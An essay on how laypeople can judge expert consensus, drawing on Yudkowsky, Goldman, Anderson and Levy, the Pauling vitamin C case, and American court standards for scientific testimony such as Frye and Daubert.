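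Less than a month after Yudkowsky's exchange with John, the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) then grew by 2.3%, after a downward trend. He took this as confirmation that the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found from official figures that Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession that began in 2008. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change in its trend after Kuroda arrived. The Bank of Japan did not achieve its 2% inflation target for any sustained period until 2022.

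Barnett does not conclude that the bank was wrong to create more money, and says he knows of no strong disagreement with Sumner's general view. Sumner still believes the policy raised Japan's real output, but thinks "trillions of dollars" is too high. He points out that growth in the working-age population had slowed sharply, so the policy may have helped even though output growth stayed steady. Yudkowsky may well have picked the right economists, but the growth figures don't confirm it, and he overstated how much they had been right about.

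Yudkowsky himself raises another problem with using this case as a test. Governments are most likely to adopt an outsider's most mainstream proposals, the ones experts are least likely to think foolish. If a government tries the ten most respectable of someone's fifty policy ideas, a good record on those ten is weak evidence about the other forty.

His second example is his wife's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. An hour a day in front of a small lightbox had not helped her, but a trip to sunny Chile had. He found no published study of much brighter indoor light, so he hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600. Her symptoms mostly went away the next winter. They partly went away the winter after, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

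One patient's improvement can't show that the lights were responsible, since depression varies from year to year and people often improve when they expect to. Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. He didn't need to reject any consensus to try it, because he had found no study that tested the idea. If trying something is cheap and fairly safe, even a small chance of success may justify it.

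### Whether outsiders can pick the right cases

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has argued against modesty for years, complains that its defenders switch between two claims. The weak claim is that other people's opinions are evidence you should take into account. The strong claim is that you can't give your own view more weight than theirs, or disagree much with a consensus, unless you can name specific information that they lack. Mowshowitz accepts the weak claim. He thinks people defend the strong claim by appealing to how obvious the weak one is, and treat anyone who rejects the strong claim as arrogant.

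People do argue this way, but Lewis defends the strong claim openly, using the averaging argument about Adam and Beatrice's tree. Mowshowitz therefore needs a reason to reject the claim, as well as his complaint about how others defend it.

Mowshowitz argues that a well-informed person's opinion can stop being evidence once you have thought enough about both the question and why that person holds the opinion. Suppose a specialist's only reason for thinking a drug works is one trial. If you have read the trial and can judge it as well as she can, learning her opinion shouldn't change your view any further. This is correct in principle, but it requires you to know all her reasons and be able to assess them, and someone who has read for three hours can rarely do either. Mowshowitz also treats modesty as the right method when you can't give a question enough attention, which he says is most of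 the time. His argument therefore offers the commenter very little support.

Lewis replies that Yudkowsky's side is right only if experts do badly enough in a fair number of subjects for a careful outsider to do better, and if outsiders can tell which subjects these are. Lewis can accept that experts fail, but he argues that spotting failures afterwards is little help in identifying them beforehand, and that people who break with the experts are usually wrong more often than the experts are.

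Lewis also thinks that Yudkowsky's record counts against him. In one of the book's two main successes, a recognised authority supplied the argument, and the other was a treatment tried on one patient. Yudkowsky also made an admitted mistake about Taubes. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, considers the record of Yudkowsky and his circle very strong. Neither Lewis nor Bensinger had a list of predictions drawn up in advance, so each could count the cases he remembered. On the evidence they offer, Lewis has the stronger argument about brief research, because a person who wants to override the experts has to show that she can tell when to do it.

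### Reading in order to understand

Someone who accepts all this may still want to read the studies. Levy thinks she should, provided she does it for the right reason.

Levy notes that, contrary to the stereotype, people who oppose official accounts are often very diligent. Members of some online groups that opposed masks during the COVID-19 pandemic analysed the infection figures for each county themselves and held tutorials on how to do it. Levy argues that this kind of research helps to produce their views. A layperson who examines the evidence may come to believe something false, or she may keep a true belief but lose her justification for it because she now knows of objections she can't answer.

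The risk to understanding is smaller. Levy defines understanding as a grasp of causes and connections, which people show when they can explain why something happened and what would have happened if things had been different. He imagines a woman who reads about the collapse of the World Trade Center until she believes that the American government was complicit. She may still be able to explain better than most people why the hijackers would have chosen those flights, or what would have happened if a plane had hit at a different angle. She understands the official account very well, though she thinks it is false. The example supports Levy's point, but it also shows that someone can come to understand a subject better while becoming badly wrong about what happened.

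Levy recommends what he calls exploratory inquiry as a way to gain understanding without losing knowledge. Pupils who test Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, often get the wrong result. They rightly conclude that they made a mistake, but they may still learn something about springs. He thinks a layperson should read about vaccines in the same spirit, expecting to meet arguments against the experts that she can't answer, just as someone looking through a book of optical illusions expects to see things that aren't there. Levy would mostly leave truth-directed inquiry, the attempt to find out who is right, to experts.

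Levy does think that many varied failures to confirm the experts' account can eventually count against it, except on the most specialised questions. He doesn't say how many, but the odds from the previous section allow a rough estimate. Suppose a layperson's attempt to confirm a consensus fails 80% of the time when the consensus is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the consensus is wrong by only 1.125. Starting from odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the consensus, she would need about 25 failures to bring them down to even. That assumes the failures are independent, but one gap in her knowledge of statistics could cause all of them. Levy advises her at that stage to take her doubts to other people, especially those who know more than she does.

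He admits that it's hard to stay in this frame of mind, and that someone who manages it is less likely to find a real error. Laypeople do occasionally find one. Levy mentions whistleblowers who happen to see evidence that officials have hidden, and indigenous people who know things about land or medicinal plants that the recognised experts have missed. Patients who learned virology influenced AIDS research. Most of these people had information or experience that the experts lacked, or took the time to become competent, and a layperson can't get either from an evening of reading published studies.

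### What other people gain from an amateur's research

Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, looks for further benefits. He begins with a list from the philosopher Jonathan Matheson, who agrees that deferring is usually the best route to knowledge. On Matheson's list, novices who examine the evidence themselves may still learn to answer objections, follow a debate they can't settle, happen to find the answer to some other question, or become humbler.

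Winokur adds that the research may benefit someone watching as well as the person doing it. He distinguishes the skills of a particular field from general skills of inquiry, such as noticing that a claim lacks evidence or knowing when to double-check. A novice lacks the field's skills but may be good at the general ones, and a less skilled friend can learn them by watching or joining in. An expert may be harder to learn from, because much of what she does depends on knowledge the friend lacks.

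Winokur thinks this works best under three conditions. The novice should be more skilled than the other person, but not so much more that the other person is bewildered. She should be making a real effort to find something out, because a half-hearted inquiry gives her fewer chances to show skill. And the subject must be easy enough for her to make some progress the other person can follow. He also suggests that she explain her reasoning aloud, since nobody can see her thinking.

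This is plausible, although Winokur argues for it from examples and doesn't test it. He acknowledges that a friend might as easily pick up bad habits, and replies that the novice should have intellectual virtues as well as skills. The benefit comes from how the novice inquires, whatever she concludes. If the commenter had posted her notes, including where she got stuck, readers might have learned much more from them than from a bare verdict that the specialists are wrong.

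### Learning what the experts think

How much someone needs to study depends on what she wants to be able to claim. Finding out what the experts believe is easiest. If there is a recent poll or an official summary, this may take only a few minutes, and what Levy calls shallow research, which relies on trustworthy sources written for non-experts, is usually enough.

People often don't check whether any experts share their criticism. Yudkowsky and John argued about whether an outsider could fault the Bank of Japan, and Yudkowsky discovered only while writing his chapter that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. The argument might have been shorter if either of them had looked this up first.

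Investigating takes longer when people disagree about who the experts are. In a public discussion in 2018, Lewis and Habryka considered the existence of God. Most theologians believe in God, but most philosophers don't. Most philosophers of religion do, at least in the United States, but perhaps religious people are more likely to choose that speciality. Lewis warned that people can keep changing their choice of experts until they get the answer they wanted. A reader can guard against this by choosing the experts before she learns their views, though on a question like this one she probably knows them already.

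### Checking what a source says

The next task is to find out whether a book or article reports its evidence correctly. *Epistemic Spot Check* describes a procedure devised by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who investigates health and other questions. You read the first few pages or the first chapter of a book, pick out a few factual claims, and check each against other sources. If several are wrong, you can expect the rest to be no better. If they are right, you can trust the author a little more, especially if you expected one of them to be false.

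Checking a few of a book's factual claims is a good way to expose a terrible book, but a poor way to tell a fairly reliable one from an excellent one. If 10% of the claims are false, a reader who checks five at random and makes no mistakes will find nothing wrong 59% of the time. If half are false, the reader will find nothing wrong only 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error in the book with 10% false claims, the reader would have to check 29 claims. At half an hour each, checking five would take an evening and checking 29 would take about two working days.

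A spot check also can't detect what an author has left out. Someone could write a misleading book about vaccines in which every sentence was accurate, by choosing which studies to mention. The opening pages may not resemble the rest, and a reader may check the easiest claims when the book's argument depends on others.

Checking several sources properly takes more work than people expect. *Review of Examine.com's vitamin write-ups* describes Van Nostrand's attempt to find out whether the website Examine.com deserved its good reputation for reports on supplements. She asked Martin Bernstoff to review several of the reports fairly thoroughly, but he completed only two shallow reviews before the demands of graduate school made him stop. She thought they were still useful and published them with a warning about their limits. Two shallow reviews may reveal that a website is obviously careless,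 but they can't show that its other reports are sound.

Barnett's correction shows what a non-expert can learn by checking a source. Yudkowsky had cited an article as an update on Japan's success. Barnett read it and found that it contained no figures for real GDP and was mostly about unemployment. Someone with no training in economics could have noticed that. But Barnett couldn't tell from this whether the bank's policy was right, and he didn't claim to.

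### Choosing between rival experts

It may take less expertise to choose between two answers than to produce one. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Mowshowitz similarly argues that you may be able to tell that an expert's estimate is too high, because it leaves out some obvious cost, without being able to produce an equally accurate one yourself.

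This helps only if there is an easy test that the experts haven't already applied. When specialists have disagreed for years, they have usually ruled out whatever an easy test could rule out. Levy says that a layperson who repeatedly fails to confirm the expert view should take this as strong evidence that she lacks the skill to judge the question. He also holds that individuals can't identify genuine authorities by their own efforts, just as they can't answer important scientific questions that way, so they have to rely on institutions to identify those authorities.

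Some disputes are much easier for a layperson to judge than others. Levy discusses David Irving, a writer who denied the Holocaust. A layperson can see that Irving is wrong by reading a book for general readers by the historian Richard Evans and the Wikipedia article on Irving, which might take a few days. She follows Evans's arguments, but she also relies on his facts and on knowing that other historians agree with him. She can do this only because almost every historian is on the same side, so it doesn't show that she could judge a dispute between two historians of equal standing.

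Yudkowsky's choice between Sumner and the Bank of Japan was harder. He had followed the bloggers long enough to see some of their predictions come true, so his verdict rested on more than one evening's reading. An outsider can check a record of predictions without mastering the theory, but has to count the failures as well as the successes and know what the theory predicts. Sumner holds that creating money does not affect the long-run level of real output, so growth figures over many years are a poor test of his advice.

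Habryka gave one of the few estimates of the time required. He was unsure whether he would trust a physicist or a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of predicting world events) on whether cold fusion is possible. But if the superforecaster had worked on the question for a week, Habryka thought there was a good chance he would trust them more than the average physicist. Lewis replied that physicists don't usually work on cold fusion and may know little about it. Habryka's estimate was a guess made in conversation about people with rare ability, so it is better to treat a week as a minimum for an ordinary reader.

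### Answering the question itself

The most demanding task is to answer the field's own question, such as whether the vaccine causes the disorder. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky (2021) describes the most serious attempt an amateur is likely to make, which is to set aside other people's conclusions as far as possible and work through the evidence directly. He says that even he rarely does this. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day, although he has never read a study of toothbrushing and doesn't know what is in toothpaste.

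To carry out such an investigation, the commenter would have to find all the main studies, including those with conflicting results. She would have to read each one in full and check how the researchers identified cases of the disorder and whether the people they compared were comparable. Then she would have to find the best criticisms of each study and decide whether the researchers had answered them. If there were 20 studies and each took her three hours, the reading alone would take 60 hours, or 20 evenings like the one she spent. If she didn't already understand the statistics, she would have to learn them first, which could take months.

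Even then, she would be trusting many people. She couldn't tell from the published papers whether a researcher had invented data or a company had withheld an unfavourable trial. She would also rely on the doctors who made the diagnoses and on the textbooks from which she learned statistics. And she might make a mistake that a specialist would catch.

Karnofsky says that these investigations seem to have shaped his way of thinking more than any other single activity. This is one person's account of what the work taught him, and it doesn't measure how often investigators reach the right answer. Someone who had done one thorough investigation might gain most from seeing how long it took, and become more cautious about questions she had studied for only an evening.

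Levy advises people who want to become experts not to start their own research until they are well on the way to expertise. Beginners don't yet know which parts of a subject matter or in what order to learn them, so they do better with close guidance. If they start their own research too soon, they may pick up false beliefs that are hard to shake off. The amount of study needed varies with the question. Levy thinks some questions are fairly open to lay investigation, while others, such as those in string theory, are beyond most people however long they study.

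## How a non-expert can judge a source, and what credentials show

A reader who can't spend months learning a subject can still try to work out whom to trust. This is hardest when two apparent experts contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between them: the arguments each gives, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their record of being right.

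Scientists can judge one another more easily than a novice can judge them, because a scientist can compare a colleague's claims with her own beliefs about the subject. A novice has no such beliefs, or doesn't trust the ones he has. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two witnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

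### What a novice can check

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's field, and novices can't tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, even if they understand it. Novices can find out whether an exoteric statement is true. Suppose a specialist says that a vaccine trial rules out a serious risk because it had 40,000 participants and followed them for long enough to catch the nerve disorder. The commenter can look up the number of participants, but she can't tell whether the follow-up was long enough or whether the conclusion follows.

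A novice can't check most of an expert's argument, so they may learn more from how each side argues. If one debater answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, which he takes as a sign of greater knowledge. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a good debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

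Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* gives an easier version of this test. For example, someone who denies evolution says no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, in which the hind legs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that no such fossils exist. Anderson calls this dialogic irrationality, and a layperson can spot it without knowing any palaeontology. If the denier had answered that two of the animals were reptiles, the layperson would have needed some palaeontology to know this was false. A layperson can therefore use the test to identify people who ignore objections, but not people who answer them badly.

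Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check one without already knowing the answers to the field's questions, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can tell whether it is true) at one time and exoteric (anyone can tell) at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, she must know something that other people don't. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

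Once a novice has identified a few experts in this way, he can reasonably trust the people they train and recommend. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which trust grows out of experience, without labels that identify the experts in advance. But people can learn from experience only if they find out who was right. If a vaccine harmed one person in 100,000, someone who knew 500 vaccinated people would have about a 0.5% chance of knowing anyone it had harmed.

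### Copied opinions and separate ones

Goldman argues that having more colleagues who agree with her does not necessarily make an expert more credible. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence for his opinion than the guru alone.

He shows this with likelihood ratios. Let H be a claim that experts X and Y both believe, and write X(H) and Y(H) for their beliefs. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is

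[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)]

The left-hand fraction is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's opinion adds. If Y is a disciple who agrees with X whether or not H is true, the right-hand fraction is 1 divided by 1, and Y's opinion adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

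Even in small groups, separate opinions are much stronger evidence than copied ones. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone speaks, and each expert gets such claims right 70% of the time. Each separate opinion in favour then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

| Who supports the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
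| Ten experts, nine of whom copied the tenth | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Three experts who judged separately | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| Ten experts who judged separately | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

If the three separate experts supported the claim and the ten who share one opinion opposed it, the three would be right about 84% of the time. Goldman also concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

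Most real experts fall somewhere between a disciple and a stranger. Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistakes. Y might have run a separate experiment, or looked for objections to X's reasoning and found it sound. Scientists who criticise each other's work usually meet this standard to some extent. But Goldman doesn't assume that any two experts are independent, because people in the same field have often learned from the same teachers and sources.

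The philosopher David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad method, but argues that opinions that depend on someone else's can still add evidence. Disciples who can't judge a guru's claims may still have been good at choosing a guru. Suppose a guru is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). If he endorses a claim that was as likely to be true as false, the claim becomes 70% likely to be true. If people are twice as likely to follow a reliable guru as a useless one, one follower raises the figure to about 77%, and three who chose him independently raise it to about 86%. No number of followers can raise it above 90%, because even a reliable guru is right only 90% of the time.

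Goldman's formula allows for this, since a follower who chooses well is somewhat more likely to repeat a claim when it is true. Coady's objection shows that a novice can't dismiss an opinion as worthless just because someone borrowed it. Most doctors have never read the vaccine studies and accept what the specialists say. Their agreement is weak evidence about the vaccine, but it shows that people who know how medicine works trust those specialists. Followers who grew up in a movement, or joined because their friends had, provide no such evidence.

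### Credentials and the ladder of expertise

Goldman treats a credential as a record of agreement among experts. He assumes that the people who award a degree believe the candidate has mastered what they consider the fundamental methods and accepts what they consider the basic facts. A credential therefore shows how experts in a field judge someone, but not whether the field has any real knowledge. For example, a diploma from a school of astrology may accurately record competence in astrology without showing that astrology works. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their credentials.

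A reader shouldn't be too impressed that everyone with a doctorate in a subject accepts its basic theory, because students who rejected the theory may have left or failed. Agreement among credentialed people means more on questions their training left open, such as whether a new vaccine causes a particular disorder.

Anderson ranks people by their expertise in a given field:

| Level | Who belongs there |
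|---|---|
| a | Laypeople |
| b | People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied field |
| c | Scientists with doctorates in other fields |
| d | Scientists with doctorates in other fields whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics |
| e | Scientists with doctorates in the field |
| f | Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field |
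| g | Scientists whose current work other experts in the field recognise and use |
| h | Leaders of the field, who have advanced its accepted theories, created its standard methods or won its major prizes |

Anderson thinks a reader should give more weight to people higher on this scale, with the weight rising especially steeply over levels f, g and h. In a highly technical subject, people at levels b and c have little expertise. Almost anyone can place a person on the scale by looking up that person's biography and list of publications.

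This makes the ladder useful to someone in a hurry, particularly for seeing that "a scientist" in a headline may be at level c. But the top levels largely measure colleagues' esteem, through citations, grants and elections to learned societies. These are harder to get for a researcher who rejects the field's consensus, whether or not she is right. So the ladder is good for ranking people within a sound field, but not for judging between a field and critics who say it is unsound.

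### Honesty and accountability

An expert may know the truth and not tell it. Anderson lists four signs of dishonesty that a layperson can look for: a conflict of interest, past misconduct such as plagiarism or faked data, misleading use of statistics or quotations, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

Goldman illustrates conflicts of interest with a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on research funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those on research funded by drug companies. Companies may fund mainly studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that their researchers distorted the results. A reader still has good reason to trust a company's favourable report less and to take an unfavourable one very seriously.

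A bias shared by a whole research community is harder to detect, because asking more of its members won't help. Goldman notes that a community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, or may leave out people who would have noticed something important.

Anderson also asks whether experts answer to their colleagues, which she calls epistemic responsibility. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data without a good reason, going to the press before making one's case to other experts, and repeating a publicly refuted claim without replying to the refutation. She also counts promoting crackpot theories on other subjects and publishing alongside crackpots. Publishing alongside crackpots is an unreliable sign, because an honest dissenter rejected by the main journals may have nowhere else to publish.

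### What a simple web search found

For the global warming case, Anderson limited herself to what a person with a high school education could find in the first few results of a Google search, or by following prominent links from them. The search led to Wikipedia articles that reported three kinds of evidence for a consensus. A review of the scientific literature had found that 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In a survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. And 32 national science academies had endorsed the theory.

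The same articles helped in judging the other side's evidence. A petition against the theory had 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those and found one active climate researcher, while six said they would no longer sign. The search also turned up a site denying the theory, but by its own account it was funded by a pro-business think-tank, and its contributors appeared to have no scientific training.

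Anderson shows convincingly that a layperson could get this question right in an evening. Yet the share of Americans who believed that most scientists think warming is happening fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. Anderson's explanation is that people can make the assessment but are not inclined to, because they see misleading news coverage, spend time with like-minded people, and tend to distrust experts whose findings threaten their values.

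It also matters that several research teams had already measured the consensus and that volunteers had summarised their work. A layperson often has much less information. In 2015, Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of Ebola vaccines, and the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members include eminent scientists, objected that the country was not ready. Both bodies could draw on people high on Anderson's ladder, but neither told the public which individuals supported its statement. Most people heard about the dispute from radio and newspapers, and searching online would have done little to help them judge who was right.

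### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

The chemist Linus Pauling is a good test of the ladder. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and later the Peace Prize. From 1970 he told the public that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds, and he later argued that they prolong the lives of people with cancer.

Pauling was at level h in chemistry, but the effect of a vitamin on cancer patients is a question for clinical medicine. His Nobel Prizes don't count there, because Anderson's top level requires leadership in the field concerned. His chemistry and his research on the molecules of the blood were relevant, so he belongs at about level d, four levels below where a reader would place him if they relied on his prizes.

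His place is less certain than that, however, because a few papers on vitamin C and cancer might seem to raise him to level f. Pauling and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, published a comparison of 100 dying cancer patients who had taken vitamin C with similar patients in a hospital's records. Those who took it apparently lived about four times as long. The Mayo Clinic then ran two trials that assigned the vitamin at random, and neither found any benefit. Pauling objected to the first because most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, and to the second because the patients stopped taking the vitamin too soon.

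Pauling published his evidence and answered his critics, so a layperson using Anderson's tests of responsibility might well have judged him responsible. The layperson would have done better to ask what most cancer specialists thought. Pauling was partly right about colds. Later trials found that people who take vitamin C regularly have slightly shorter colds, though most catch just as many.

Stimpunks' *Epistemic Trespassing* lists Pauling as a well-known example of what Ballantyne (2019) calls epistemic trespassing, in which experts judge questions outside their field. Ballantyne argues that ordinary researchers risk doing this too, especially when their work crosses disciplines.

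Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, defines trespassing more narrowly, as settling a question in another field by one's own assessment of the evidence. Under this definition, experts may still ask questions, collaborate, or repeat what that field's experts say. Pauling was not trespassing when he suggested that doctors test vitamin C on cancer patients, but he was when he insisted that it worked after their trials had found that it didn't.

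Trespassers are sometimes right, because their skills may carry over or the field they enter may be corrupt. But they often can't tell whether either is true in their own case. A layperson may not know who is trespassing. Levy discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. The philosopher Johnny Brennan classes Happer as a trespasser, but climate science relies heavily on physics, so Happer's job title doesn't settle whether he is one.

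### Whether an argument can replace its author's standing

Pauling's supporters could have said that his prizes and field were irrelevant, and that people should look at his evidence. Yudkowsky defends a general version of this idea, which he calls "argument screens off authority". If you have counted the coins in a jar, it no longer matters whether a banker or a child told you the total. Similarly, once you have fully assessed an argument, knowing who made it should not change how likely you think its conclusion is. In symbols, with H as the conclusion, P(H | argument, author) = P(H | argument).

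Yudkowsky argues that experts deserve trust because good arguments tend to persuade them, so someone who already knows how good an argument is gains nothing from learning that it persuaded an expert. He admits that nobody can ignore authority entirely, since an expert is more likely to know of evidence that the argument leaves out.

The principle is correct, but it depends on the word "fully". Suppose that 90% of a specialist's arguments about vaccines are sound, compared with 20% of a certain blogger's. A reader checks one argument from each and finds no mistakes. If the reader would have caught any mistake, both arguments are certainly sound, and it no longer matters who wrote them. But if the reader catches only 30% of flawed arguments, the specialist's argument is now 93% likely to be sound, and the blogger's only 26%. Both figures are close to where they started, so almost all of the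 difference between them still comes from who wrote the arguments.

Even a reader who caught 95% of flawed arguments should give the blogger's argument only an 83% chance of being sound. Few people with three hours to research the question are that good at spotting flaws in epidemiology.

A novice can still apply the principle to the parts of an argument that she can check completely, such as whether a quoted figure appears in the paper cited for it. If the figure is missing, the citation is wrong, whatever the author's reputation.

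### Whether the criteria require expertise

Levy accepts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria separate good experts from bad ones, and that people use them all the time. But he argues that when a dispute has gone on for years and both sides look respectable, a novice would need expertise to apply the criteria reliably.

Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if it is suitably independent, and critics of climate science often say that the consensus is groupthink. To judge that charge, a novice has to know how much scientists in the field ought to depend on one another. Scientists have to do so a great deal. For example, a physics paper that Hardwig discusses had 99 authors, and most biologists accept parts of evolutionary theory on trust. The right amount of reliance differs between fields, and Levy thinks that only people who know the field can judge it.

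A source's interests are similarly hard to judge. Critics point out that climate scientists also depend on grants and want prestige. The usual reply is that anyone who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that gathering strong evidence against such a well-established theory would take many years and many laboratories, and that a dissenter would struggle to fund the work. He doesn't believe that climate scientists are as compromised as oil industry lobbyists, but he thinks a novice with serious doubts would have trouble establishing this.

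Track records are often less clear than in Goldman's eclipse example. If your new brake pads work, you can tell that your mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether you needed them. Experts disagree about some results. One study linked the recession that began in 2008 to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, yet there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy adds that a record clear enough for novices to read would usually have ended the dispute already.

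A non-expert can't settle a dispute over expert consensus by checking credentials, because people on both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, sided with the people who cast doubt on climate science. Opponents of COVID-19 vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of the technology behind some of those vaccines.

Levy concludes that a novice who picks a side in such a dispute is doing what a trespassing expert does, with even less chance of success. He thinks people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts an institute that denies climate change will trust the speakers it recommends, just as someone who trusts a university trusts its professors, and may check their qualifications just as carefully. Better checking won't correct the initial trust if it is misplaced. Levy would therefore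 put less effort into teaching people the criteria and more into improving the information around them, for example by making genuine experts more prominent than charlatans.

The philosophers Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer have replied to Levy. According to their abstract on PhilPeople, Levy accuses novices who rely on general criteria of committing a kind of fallacy. They say there are reasons to be wary of his view, and they propose an approach that is more generous to novices. They also charge Levy with radical scepticism about whether novices can gain knowledge from experts at all.

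Levy replied in *Knowledge about skepticism* (*Erkenntnis*, June 2026) that the charge is a misreading. He holds that novices do gain knowledge from experts and can be rationally justified in what they learn. He denies only that the criteria give this knowledge the foundation Goldman wanted. This matches what he wrote in 2024, that our trust in experts isn't groundless. But his earlier paper also called using the criteria in lasting disputes irresponsible and unreliable, so his critics understandably took him to be more sceptical than he is.

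### What the criteria can still do

Levy's argument is strongest for disputes between two well-qualified sides, especially if one of them has spent money to look respectable. It is weaker for a reader new to a question. A public dispute can continue because its participants refuse to give up, even though a newcomer could settle it quickly. The climate petition, for example, was still circulating long after anyone could look up how few of its signers were climate scientists.

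The criteria are better at ruling people out than at choosing between those who remain. A novice can often see that a supposed expert has no training in the subject, has never published on it, or keeps repeating a claim without answering objections. She can usually also find out what most specialists think, if someone has surveyed them. Both tasks require her to trust some source, such as an encyclopedia or a university's website. As Levy says, the criteria give little help to a person who distrusts all such sources.

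A novice can also learn something about how independent the experts are without judging how much scientists ought to rely on one another. Suppose the commenter finds a retired immunologist who says that the vaccine causes the disorder and that the specialists who deny it are copying each other. She can't tell whether the immunologist has read the studies correctly, but she can normally find in the papers where the data came from and who paid for the work. If four studies used patient records from four countries, and different organisations paid for them, the specialists were not all relying on one source. They could still share a mistaken method, which she probably wouldn't notice. If all four used the same records, the immunologist has a point about independence, and the commenter should be less confident in the consensus, but she still has no good reason to think the vaccine causes the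 disorder.

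## How courts, encyclopedias, journalists and medicine credit sources

A commenter who can't decide between a retired immunologist and the vaccine specialists can suspend judgement, but if someone sues the manufacturer and wants the immunologist to testify, a judge has to decide whether to allow it. Wikipedia's editors, newspaper reporters and the panels that write medical guidelines also have to decide which sources to use, often on subjects they have never studied. Each group has its own rules or habits for this.

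### What an American judge must find

For much of the twentieth century, American judges could leave it to scientists to decide whether scientific evidence was reliable. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man appealing his murder conviction argued that the jury should have heard the result of a blood-pressure test, an early lie detector. The court ruled that the principle behind such evidence must have gained "general acceptance" in its field, and that the test's principle had not. A judge applying *Frye* makes a second-order assessment by identifying the relevant scientists and finding out what most of them accept.

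*Expertise on Trial* (2018), a law review article on whether courts can handle science, points out that a judge applying the general acceptance test must first choose whose opinions count. Handwriting analysis will easily pass if only handwriting examiners count, but it may not if statisticians count too. The judge must also decide how general the acceptance has to be. A 90% threshold would exclude a lot of well-supported new science. Although the test is famous, judges in one sample of federal civil cases relied on it only 5% of the time between 1980 and 1993.

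The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), though some states still use the older test. Families had claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, caused birth defects. The trial judge excluded their scientific evidence because it relied on methods, such as animal studies, that the field did not generally accept for proving causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could not be the only test, and that judges must decide for themselves whether a method is reliable. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and how widely scientists accept it.

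The families still lost. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, a lower court found that their experts had done the research for the lawsuit, had not published it and had not explained their methods. The experts had offered only their qualifications, conclusions and assurances, and the court said "that's not enough".

The current federal rule is in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), which took effect in December 2023. If the other side objects to an expert, the side that called the expert must show that the witness is qualified. It must also show that four things are more likely than not:

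- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on enough facts or data
- the methods are reliable
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

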